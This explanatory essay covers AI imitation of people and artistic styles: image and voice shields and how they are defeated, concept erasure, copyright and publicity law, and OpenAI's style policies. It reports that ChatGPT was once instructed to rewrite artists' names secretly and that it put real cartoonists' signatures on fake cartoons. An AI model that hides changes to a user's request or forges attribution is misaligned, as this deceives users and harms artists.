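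A company could add a signed statement of an actor's consent to a video's metadata. YouTube would then have to check who signed it and what it allowed. The statement would also need to identify the exact video the actor approved, because a scammer could copy it into another file. A missing statement would not prove that someone had refused, because many people who agree to appear in a friend's video will never sign anything.

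## Can technical shields stop a model from learning a person or an artist?

Likeness detection and takedown rules help only after someone has made a copy. Researchers have also tried two ways to prevent copying. People can use software to slightly alter their photographs, recordings or artwork before publishing them, so that a model learns the wrong thing. Developers can also remove a person or a style from a model that has already learned it.

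### Small changes that mislead a model

A digital photograph is a long list of numbers, and a shield slightly raises or lowers them. Call the photograph *x*, the change *δ* and the model's weights *θ*. The software looks for the change that makes the model's error *L* as large as possible:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_{\infty}\le\eta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta)$$

The condition under "max" prevents any single number from changing by more than *η*, so that people looking at the photograph hardly notice.

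A shield can also steer the model towards a particular wrong answer. If *Φ* is the part of the model that turns a picture into features and *t* is a misleading target picture, the software solves:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(t)\rVert^{2}\quad\text{with } \delta \text{ kept small}$$

PhotoGuard uses this second approach to protect a photograph from AI editing. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, let each colour value change by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a value of 120 could end up anywhere from 104 to 136. In each of 200 small steps, the software calculates which way to shift every value, then trims any change that exceeds the limit. With plain grey as the target, the editing model processes the photograph as if it were close to a grey picture. When the researchers asked the model to turn a photograph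 of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture, the result was unrealistic. Random noise of the same strength had little effect, so the protection comes from the pattern of the changes.

Glaze protects an artist's style by altering each artwork so that, to a model, it resembles a copy that software has redone in another style, such as Van Gogh's. The copy keeps the subject and composition, so the alteration mostly affects style. Someone who fine-tunes a model on the protected works should then get pictures in the wrong style. In the tests reported in *Glaze* (2023), artists rated the protection successful about 93% of the time, compared with under 5% for unprotected art.

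Anti-DreamBooth, named after the popular fine-tuning method DreamBooth, protects a face against fine-tuning. It maximises the model's error, as in the first formula, but *θ* is no longer fixed, because someone copying the face will train the model on the protected photographs. The software therefore alternates between training a stand-in model and adjusting the photographs to increase that model's error.

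AntiFake, which Yu, Zhai and Zhang presented in 2023, protects voice recordings. In a voice-cloning system, an identity embedding determines whose voice the system produces. According to the 2025 survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, AntiFake shifts that embedding away from the real speaker's, so the clone should sound like someone else. It calculates the change using several models, to make it more likely to work on models not used in the calculation.

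With all these tools, stronger protection means lower quality. More than 92% of the artists in the Glaze study would post work altered at the tool's standard level, but only about a third would accept changes four times as strong, which are plainly visible.

### What if unprotected photographs are already online?

Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, tested their shield on 50 people from each of two collections of face photographs. They fine-tuned a model on four photographs of each person, generated 30 pictures per prompt, and used a face recogniser to compare the results with the real person. They also gave the model different mixtures of protected and unprotected photographs. These are the results for one collection:

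| Protected photographs | Unprotected photographs | Similarity to the real person | Pictures with no detectable face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.33 | 63% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.43 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.53 | 29% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.61 | 8% |
| 0 | 4 | 0.63 | 7% |

The shield worked well when all four photographs were protected. In a separate test, 40 people counted how many of the six generated pictures in each set showed the right person, and the average fell from 3.7 to 1.2. But protecting only one of the four photographs made almost no difference. The shield was also weaker on the other collection of faces, where similarity fell only from 0.68 to 0.50 with every photograph protected.

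The actor in the invented headphone advertisement would therefore gain very little from a shield, because an imitator could use thousands of existing photographs and film frames. A student would also gain very little, because classmates can take a new picture with a phone.

The Glaze results were more encouraging. Artists still rated the protection successful 87% of the time when only a quarter of the works used for fine-tuning had it. The two tests measured different things, so the better result may not mean Glaze is a stronger shield. An artist may reject a copy because the brushwork is slightly off, while a fake photograph can do harm as long as the face is recognisable.

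### How well do the shields hold up?

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested the shields Glaze, Anti-DreamBooth and Mist against methods of getting round them. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, fine-tuned a model on 18 protected images by each, and generated pictures from ten prompts. Crowd workers compared these with pictures from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. Five workers judged each pair, giving 50 judgements per artist for each combination of shield and method.

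The workers would prefer the picture based on protected art about half the time if a shield did nothing, and almost never if it worked very well. With the most effective of the four methods the researchers tried, the median artist's score was above 40% for all three tools, meaning that the workers preferred the copy made from protected art in more than 20 of 50 judgements. The shields still made the copies a little worse, but probably not by enough to put off a customer who wanted a cheap imitation.

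Glaze scored 30% even when Hönig and colleagues made no attempt to defeat it, while its developers' results implied a score of at most 10%. The researchers had fine-tuned the model with slightly different software, which a real copyist might do without knowing that the art was protected.

Ten artists is a small sample, and the judges were not artists. Most of the artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose weaknesses in the tools. The researchers argue that ordinary people's opinions still matter because they are potential buyers. The results also counter the objection that copying succeeds only when the model already knows a famous style, since the best method scored about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%).

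A year later, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, showed that software can both recognise protected art and strip the protection from it. They tested Glaze and NightShade, a tool that tries to make a model associate an artist's style with unrelated things. Artists had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge. LightShed detected 99.98% of NightShade images and didn't wrongly flag any unprotected ones. Those figures don't measure how completely it removes the protection or how well it detects Glaze.

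Accurate detection could also help artists, because a company that recognises a protected picture can infer that its maker probably objects to AI training and leave the picture out. This would work only with companies that choose to respect the artist's objection.

The most recent of these studies, *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), suggests that shields become easier to defeat as ordinary AI tools improve. It reports eight case studies of attacks on six kinds of protection, including UnGANable, a 2023 shield against face manipulation. The researchers kept only faces that UnGANable had protected successfully, so the share of manipulated versions that matched the original person rose from zero before the attack to 77.8% after it.

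UnGANable was a fairly easy target because it defends against an older type of generator, and a much simpler attack also restored 63% of the matches. It is more worrying that the attack tends to work better with newer models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 restored 63% of the matches, while the newer Stable Diffusion 3 restored 77.8%, and newer models generally did better in the other case studies too. The researchers then tried adapting two of the shields to their attack, but it still worked.

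### Newer shields

Much recent research is aimed at making one shield work against many models. Anti-DreamBooth worked well when its designers prepared photographs with one version of Stable Diffusion and tested them on another, but those versions are closely related. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) reports that protection often weakens against models with a different design. *MIRAGE* (2026) makes the stronger claim that protective changes to images do not transfer from one diffusion model to another.

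*MIRAGE* is aimed at commercial editing services, whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect. Its subtitle calls the approach "false moderation", meaning that the altered photograph should trigger the service's own safety checks. Those checks are a clever target because services such as ChatGPT already refuse some edits. But developers have a reason to break the shield, since to them a harmless photograph that triggers a refusal is a bug. The approach also can't help against an open model that someone runs at home without safety checks.

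*SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that existing defences could not effectively prevent voice cloning and failed against more robust training methods. It introduces a tool that alters recordings before upload, using a pattern intended to work against many speech models. *Enkidu* (2025) is designed to protect speech in real time, which would matter for phone calls and live streams, where there is no time to process a file first.

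Researchers who propose a new shield have a reason to find fault with the old ones, but their criticisms here agree with what the attackers found. The new tools also need tests by people who did not build them, since Glaze did much better in its developers' tests than in those by Hönig and colleagues.

### Is a temporary shield worth having?

The Glaze team confirmed that the strongest attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and released version 2.1 with extra protection. But it argued that the attack often spoils the picture, especially faces, high-contrast work and detailed textures, because it removes some of the artist's own detail along with the shield. Art with smooth areas of flat colour is more vulnerable. This fits Hönig and colleagues' finding that protection varied greatly between artists, but artists have no easy way to check how well Glaze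 protects their own work.

The two sides disagree more deeply about whether artists should use a shield that will eventually fail. Hönig and colleagues worry that such a shield gives artists a false sense of security and leads them to publish work they would otherwise have withheld. The Glaze team replies that antivirus software and spam filters are imperfect too, and that artists are losing income now.

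Which side is right depends on what the artist would do without the tool. An illustrator who has to post a portfolio to find clients will publish anyway, so even a weak shield helps a little. A painter who uploads a private archive only because Glaze seems to make it safe could end up worse off.

Unlike an antivirus company, which can update the program on a customer's computer when a new threat appears, an artist can't update a picture that a stranger has already downloaded. The Glaze team expects artists to protect their images again with each new version. That helps with future downloads, but the old copies remain in archives and training collections, and a copyist can keep them until someone develops a better attack.

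The copyist can also try several methods against a single defence, which the artist had to choose before knowing what those methods would be. Suppose four methods each have an independent 30% chance of defeating a particular shield. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

Salman and colleagues recognized this problem when they introduced PhotoGuard, and proposed that AI developers help solve it. A developer could offer a tool for protecting photographs, then train each later model to respond to the same hidden pattern, so that old photographs would stay protected. This could work for a company's own services, but it needs the cooperation of every major developer, and someone with an open model could retrain it to remove this response. A developer willing to do this could instead agree to honor a "do not edit" watermark, which would not need to disrupt the model.

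### Removing a person from the model

Concept erasure changes the model instead of the photograph, so it can deal with pictures that are already online, which a shield cannot. It is meant to make a prompt containing an erased name produce something more general. For example, one technique in *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, replaces "Leonardo DiCaprio" with "celebrity".

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, developed a method that can erase 100 people at once. It has three stages:

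1. It adjusts how the model reads the rest of the prompt. In "a photo of Bill Clinton smiling", the words around the name pick up traces of it, and those traces alone can be enough to bring back the face.
2. It trains a small LoRA add-on for each person, which weakens the link between the name and the parts of the picture where that person would appear.
3. It merges the add-ons into the model in a way that limits interference between them.

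The second stage focuses on the later steps of image generation. A portrait starts as a vague outline that could be anyone and becomes a particular person only as details appear. Changing the early steps would also damage images of other people with similar names, such as Bill Murray.

The researchers picked 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 could depict recognisably. They erased 100 from the model and tried to preserve its ability to depict the other 100, then used celebrity-recognition software to identify the faces in the pictures it generated afterwards.

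| Version of the model | Erased people still recognised | Other people still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| MACE with two of its safeguards for other people removed | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| Full MACE | 4.3% | 84.6% |

The middle row shows why erasure is difficult. The 100 people are almost completely removed, but the model can no longer draw most of the other celebrities. The full method is a much better compromise, though it loses about a tenth of the successful pictures of other celebrities, and about one picture in 23 still shows a recognisable erased person. With millions of users, that would be a lot of pictures, so a developer would still need to check the output.

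Lu and colleagues also erased the styles of 100 artists. A score for how well pictures matched the artist's name fell from 29.6 to 22.6 for the erased artists, but only from 28.9 to 28.6 for 100 other artists. On ordinary captions, the score for how well pictures matched the text fell from 31.3 to 29.5.

The researchers checked synonyms mainly for objects, so the celebrity test doesn't show whether another spelling of a celebrity's name would bring the face back. Performance also declined as the number of erased people rose from 10 to 100, and the researchers warn that erasing thousands could be a problem. A general opt-out list could easily include thousands of people.

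Erasure also doesn't stop a user from uploading a photograph of the person or fine-tuning an open model on new pictures of them. People who already have the original model can keep using it. Erasure doesn't help private people, because the model never learned them by name.

Erasure is most useful for a company that runs its model on its own servers and wants to honour a famous person's objection. The company can update the model for all its users at once, with far less computing than retraining would take. Lu and colleagues estimate that retraining Stable Diffusion would take over 150,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. An actor who withdraws consent could therefore ask for erasure as a quick remedy, but a model that rarely draws the actor may still contain much of what it learned from the actor's pictures.

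### Who should still use a shield?

Artists with a textured style, little work online and a steady supply of new pieces would probably benefit most from a shield like Glaze. The Glaze website says the tool protects against people who fine-tune a model on one artist's work, but does little for styles that popular models already know, such as impressionism or well-known kinds of anime. It also calls Glaze "not a permanent solution". The tool is free and has an invitation-only web version for artists without a powerful computer, so the main drawbacks are the time it takes and some loss of image quality.

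The case for using shields is weaker for faces and voices than for art. A shield may help someone who is about to publish their first few photographs by stopping a casual copyist who uses an old model and gives up after one bad result. A determined stalker will try other tools or find an unprotected picture. Anyone facing that threat would do better to keep photographs and recordings private where possible, even if software has marked them as protected.

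## Where does imitating a style become copying an identity?

Artists turn to tools like Glaze partly because copyright law gives them little help when someone copies only their style. Copyright protects particular expression, such as a drawing or a paragraph, and leaves ideas, methods and general style free for others to use. An illustrator can sue over a copied picture of a fox, but not over a new picture of a badger in the same loose ink lines and muted greens.

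Style matters in copyright when someone copies it together with the content of a particular work. In 1976 *The New Yorker* ran a Saul Steinberg cover that drew a few Manhattan blocks in detail and shrank the rest of the world to a strip near the horizon. The poster for the 1984 film *Moscow on the Hudson* used a similar view of New York, similar buildings and the same sketchy lines. A federal judge ruled for Steinberg in 1987, treating style as one ingredient of expression, although nobody could own the idea of a New Yorker's self-centred map. An AI picture that copies an artist's style and the composition of a known work therefore carries much more legal risk than one that copies only the style.

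Publicity law protects the person rather than the work, so it can cover a recognisable voice. That is why the voice actors' publicity claim against Lovo survived while their copyright claim over its clones of their voices failed. Judge Oetken called the clones "imperfect mimicry", which copyright does not cover, according to Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025).

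### Why a singer's manner is hard to classify

A singer's voice conveys both style and identity, whereas a painter's brushwork doesn't show what the painter looks like. Other singers can learn stylistic choices such as sliding up to a note, coming in behind the beat or growling at the end of a line. The timbre produced by a particular singer's throat and mouth is much harder to learn, and it is a large part of how listeners recognize who is singing.

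In *Midler* and *Waits*, the courts protected the singer's voice but not the style. That distinction works fairly well for people, because most singers who borrow someone's phrasing still sound like themselves. A music model has no voice of its own, so if it learned a way of phrasing mostly from one singer's records, it may reproduce that singer's timbre as well. A request for "smoky jazz singing, slightly behind the beat" could therefore produce singing that only shares a style or singing that imitates a particular person's voice, and the developer can't tell which from the prompt alone.

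A novelist's "voice" is only a metaphor, because a sentence can remind readers of Margaret Atwood without containing a physical trace of her.

### The Studio Ghibli pictures

When OpenAI launched its new image generator in March 2025, it acknowledged that using some artists' names in a prompt could produce pictures resembling their work. It said it was taking "a conservative approach" in which the system would refuse requests for the style of a living artist.

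Within days, users had filled social media with selfies, family photographs and memes redrawn in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company that Hayao Miyazaki co-founded. Sam Altman made a Ghibli-style portrait his profile picture. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, interpreted the refusal rule as the end of the trend, but OpenAI had not banned Ghibli-style pictures. It told Fortune (2025) that it "permits broader studio styles" and praised what fans had made with them.

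A reasonable argument for treating studios differently from individual artists is that many people create a studio's style, so it is harder to say whose it is. Studio Ghibli's look owes a great deal to Hayao Miyazaki, but also to his fellow director Isao Takahata and to painters such as Kazuo Oga, who was art director on *My Neighbor Totoro*.

Here, though, the exception largely defeated the rule. Miyazaki was alive, and 404 Media's *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is ‘Insult to Life Itself’* described the pictures as in both his style and the studio's. In a 2016 documentary, he had said he would never want to use such technology in his work. Under OpenAI's rule, a user couldn't ask for Miyazaki's style by name but could get something very close by naming his company. An illustrator who works alone under a business name might lose protection in the same way.

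ChatGPT did not apply the policy consistently either. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* reports that some test requests for Ghibli-style pictures produced copyright warnings, while others produced the pictures.

The White House also made a Ghibli-style picture of a crying woman being deported (University of Sydney, 2025). An artist could object to such a use even if no viewer thought the studio had drawn the picture. But an artist usually has no legal claim when propaganda copies only their style, whereas Tom Waits had one when an advertiser imitated his voice.

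### Which rule applies now?

OpenAI used to be stricter. Willison (2023) reproduced instructions for its earlier image generator, DALL-E 3, that ruled out the style of any artist whose last work was less than 100 years old. That covered Picasso and Frida Kahlo but not Van Gogh or Klimt. Users could still get a picture, but ChatGPT had to replace the artist's name with three adjectives, an artistic movement or era, and the main medium. According to UTS, OpenAI's earlier models also refused to imitate studio styles. The 2025 rule protected only the styles of living individuals, so users could request an artist's style as soon as the artist died.

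It is unclear whether the living-artist rule still applies. OpenAI's safety report on Images 2.0, from April 2026, does not mention artists' styles, and neither does its report on Images 2.5, released that September.

ChatGPT's behaviour in October 2026 suggests that any remaining rule often fails. The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026) quotes an investigation by Andrew Deck of Nieman Lab, who found ChatGPT putting the signatures of more than 15 real cartoonists on fake *New Yorker* cartoons. They included living artists such as Emily Flake and Liza Donnelly, and Steinberg, who died in 1999. *Το ChatGPT βάζει πραγματικές υπογραφές σκιτσογράφων του New Yorker σε σκίτσα* (2026), from the Greek news site LiFO, reports that OpenAI restricted some prompts after Deck asked about this, but the signatures kept appearing.

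A magazine's house style is much like a studio's, and these cartoons show a problem with exempting both. A model learns a collective style from individual artists' work and can reproduce something that belongs to only one of them. Brendan Loper, one of the cartoonists, called his signature a "certificate of authenticity". People can enjoy a new cartoon without a real cartoonist's signature on it, so OpenAI could block signatures without restricting style. TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* reports that the output also resembled published cartoons in content, which makes it more like the Steinberg poster.

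Other systems have different limits on imitation. OpenAI said that Sora, until it closed in April 2026, blocked attempts to make music that imitated living artists or existing works. Suno says its music generator replaces artists' names with descriptions of genres. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* bans artists' names and phrases such as "in the style of" from the prompts, titles and keywords of AI-generated submissions to its stock image marketplace. Chatbots have been more permissive with prose. In a 2025 experiment, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all imitated acclaimed novelists, including Atwood and Salman Rushdie.

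One partial justification for treating prose differently from pictures is that a single generated picture can replace a commission, but replacing a novel takes more than a page of prose. This justification becomes less convincing as models get better at writing whole books.

### Does the imitation replace the artist?

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) also provides some of the best evidence on whether AI imitations could compete with human work. In the experiment, graduates of leading US writing programmes and the three chatbots wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Twenty-eight readers with the same kind of training and 516 college-educated members of the public compared one human and one AI passage at a time, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written passage and the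 one closer to the author's style.

When the chatbots worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages on both counts. General readers had no clear preference on style and thought the AI passages were better written. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors, and both groups came to prefer the AI:

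| Estimated chance of choosing the fine-tuned AI passage | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Better written | 58% | 70% |

Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author, about 0.3% of what the human writers would have charged for a manuscript of that length. The $81 excludes the cost of turning the raw text into a publishable novel. Authors who had written more were not noticeably easier to imitate, so a short career may offer little protection.

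A follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), found the same reversal among expert readers. After learning that they had preferred AI writing, many of the writers interviewed valued the process and intention behind a work more than its quality.

These results show that AI can compete with people hired to imitate an author, but not that it can replace the author, because nobody compared the AI passages with new work by Atwood or Rushdie. The readers also weren't buying anything, and some people buy a novel because of who wrote it. But the chatbots in the first experiment are now old, and newer ones may need less help to write equally well.

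The evidence on visual artists is less systematic. In *Tattoo artists beset by requests for unworkable AI pieces*, Waldman (2026) describes Justine Proulx, a Winnipeg tattooist. About 90% of her clients bring in AI-generated designs that would not work as tattoos, and some of them made the designs by feeding her own style into a generator. These clients still want Proulx to do the tattoo, but they have used AI for part of the design work, and she has to explain why the results would not work.

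Substitution also matters in copyright law, because US courts consider the effect on the market when they decide whether training is fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that AI companies' training on books was fair use, but they disagreed about competition from new works that copy no particular text. Judge William Alsup compared it to the competition that results from teaching schoolchildren to write well. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison and thought flooding the market with such works could cause serious harm, but the authors who sued in his case had presented no meaningful evidence of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence, though lost sales would be stronger evidence.

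### Should a model refuse a living artist's style?

The substitution evidence supports a narrower rule than refusing every request that names an artist. Fine-tuning on an author's complete works changed the trained readers' preferences, and a filter on artists' names in ordinary prompts would not have stopped that. A company that sells fine-tuning could require permission before a customer trains a model on one living person's collected work. This would target large-scale imitation while still letting a student try a paragraph in Atwood's style.

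Using the artist's name raises a separate problem. An illustrator may spend twenty years becoming known for a certain kind of picture, and other people can then type her name into an image generator to get such pictures without paying her. If they also put her name in titles and tags, someone searching for her work may find imitations instead. Adobe's marketplace rule keeps artists' names out of titles and tags, and other services could do the same even if they allow the pictures.

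Many artists also object that they never agreed to let AI companies train on their work. The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker* reports that OpenAI's 2024 licensing deal with the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, did not allow it to train on the cartoons. If OpenAI trained on them anyway, the cartoonists have a serious complaint, but refusing requests for their styles would not fix it, because the model would still use what it had learned from them when someone asked for "a witty magazine cartoon". The objection therefore supports licensing training data more than it supports refusing prompts.

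The main argument against refusal is that art develops by imitation. Around 1911 Picasso and Braque painted Cubist pictures so alike that museum visitors still confuse them. Artists can answer that a human follower needs years to learn a style, while a model can make thousands of imitations in an afternoon. That difference matters for their income, but it is an objection to imitation in large quantities, and a single birthday card in an illustrator's style does her little harm.

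It is also often unclear who owns a style. Two living illustrators may have learned the same loose ink line from the same dead teacher. If a model refuses to imitate only the better-known one, it gives that artist a kind of monopoly on the style. Refusals can also block lawful work, such as an art teacher's comparison of two painters, a parody of a famous cartoonist, or an illustrator's sketches in her own style.

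On balance, a blanket refusal goes too far, but there is a case for not treating a living illustrator's name as an ordinary style setting. For pictures, replacing the name with a description, as DALL-E 3 did, is a reasonable compromise. Its main fault was secrecy, because ChatGPT had instructions not to mention the policy, and users should know when the system has changed their request. It also gives the artist only modest protection, because a good enough description may produce almost the same picture.

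### Tests that fail on their own

One possible test is whether a request names the person. This is easy to check, but users can avoid it by describing the person instead. "The gravel-voiced singer who sued a snack company" identifies Tom Waits without naming him. The test would also block a student who names two painters only to ask how their use of colour differs.

**Recognition by an ordinary audience.** Most people would not know Paul Lehrman's voice, though his colleagues recognised Lovo's clone of it. Millions of people can recognise a Ghibli-style picture that copies no one's face or voice. Used alone, this test would therefore wrongly allow the voice clone and wrongly forbid the picture. Ordinary audiences can also be unreliable judges of style. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how far readers agreed about which prompted passage was closer to an author's style. On a scale where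 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, general readers scored 0.10 and trained readers 0.58.

A fake *New Yorker* cartoon can carry a convincing forgery of Emily Flake's signature even though the drawing itself is not realistic.

**Presentation as the person's own work.** Lovo sold its clones under invented names, but it was still selling Lehrman's and Sage's voices.

One possible test is whether the imitation replaces someone's paid work. The cartoonist Jason Adam Katzenstein told Nieman Lab that AI is trying to make individual cartoonists obsolete "because we cost money and take time". But an AI-generated cartoon that resembles nobody's work could also cost him a sale, so this test doesn't separate copying from ordinary competition. It also misses voice clones of private people who were never paid for their voices.

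A case reported by The A.V. Club shows that someone can copy much of a performer's act without copying their identity. The comedian George Brett Olson found an AI-generated woman performing his jokes with his movements, in an outfit of the same colour as his. She did not have his voice or face, and the account did not claim to be him. His best legal argument is probably copyright in the wording of his routine. A model that checks only for imitation of a person's identity would miss this kind of theft.

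A more workable approach is to check the output first. If it contains something that identifies one real person, such as their face, voice or signature, the developer should generally require consent, whether or not the user typed a name. If it contains only an artist's manner of working, the developer should treat it as style and ask whether the user plans to present it as the artist's own work. The five tests can then serve as evidence. For example, a name in the prompt suggests whom to check for, and realism makes deception more likely.

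### Six requests

| Request | Best response |
|---|---|
| A 1970s-style country song about a broken tractor | Help |
| The same song in a named living singer's voice | Refuse without the singer's permission, and offer another voice |
| The same song in "a gravelly growl, like a fairground barker" | Change the answer if the voice comes out too close to a real singer's |
| A fox in the snow in a named living illustrator's manner | Change the answer by describing the manner, and add no signature |
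| A two-page ghost story in a named living novelist's manner | Help |
| A photograph of "the actor who plays the detective", holding headphones | Refuse if the description points to one real actor |

An AI-generated country song is safe only if its voice doesn't imitate a real singer's, so a developer should check the finished song even when the prompt looks harmless.

People will disagree about whether to imitate the named singer when the user wants a parody. A comedian might want the singer's voice to perform an absurd song about tax returns, and several replica laws make exceptions for parody. But someone can take a realistic clip out of its comic context and post it without a label. A developer could instead offer an impression exaggerated enough that nobody would mistake it for the singer. Some satirists will find that too tame, and they have a point when the target is powerful and the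 joke depends on realism.

For the gravelly growl, the difficulty is deciding how close is too close. Suppose a developer compares each new voice with 10,000 famous singers, and its software wrongly matches one pair of different people in 10,000. If the comparisons are independent, about 63% of entirely new voices will match at least one singer by chance:

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.63$$

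The developer would throw away most of its original voices. If it compared each voice only with the five singers the prompt most strongly suggests, the false alarms would fall to about 0.05%, but it would miss an accidental resemblance to anyone else. A false alarm does little harm here, because the developer can generate another voice in seconds.

Reasonable people disagree most about the request for a fox in the illustrator's style. Someone who cares most about creative freedom will say the law allows the picture and the model should draw it, while someone who lives on commissions will say the user should hire the illustrator. The model could instead draw a fox in, say, loose ink and muted greens, without using the illustrator's name to set the style. If the illustrator has agreed to let people use her style, or is the one asking, the model should follow the original request.

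It can be fair to help imitate the novelist but not the illustrator, because two pages of pastiche are unlikely to lose the novelist a sale, while one finished picture can lose the illustrator a job. If the user wants a whole novel to sell to the same readers, the two cases are much more alike, and it would make sense in both to describe the style instead of using the name. Whether the user wants two pages or a whole novel, the model should not help put the novelist's name on the cover.

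Asking for a photograph of "the actor who plays the detective" is the same request as the headphone advertisement, but without the actor's name. If the description fits only one actor, the developer should treat it as a name. "A warm, trustworthy man in his fifties" fits millions of people, so the model should generate the image, and generate another if the face turns out to be a star's. A person who happens to look like the actor should be free to upload their own photograph and use it to advertise headphones, because it is their face too. But they should not be free to add a clone of the actor's voice or use the actor's name.
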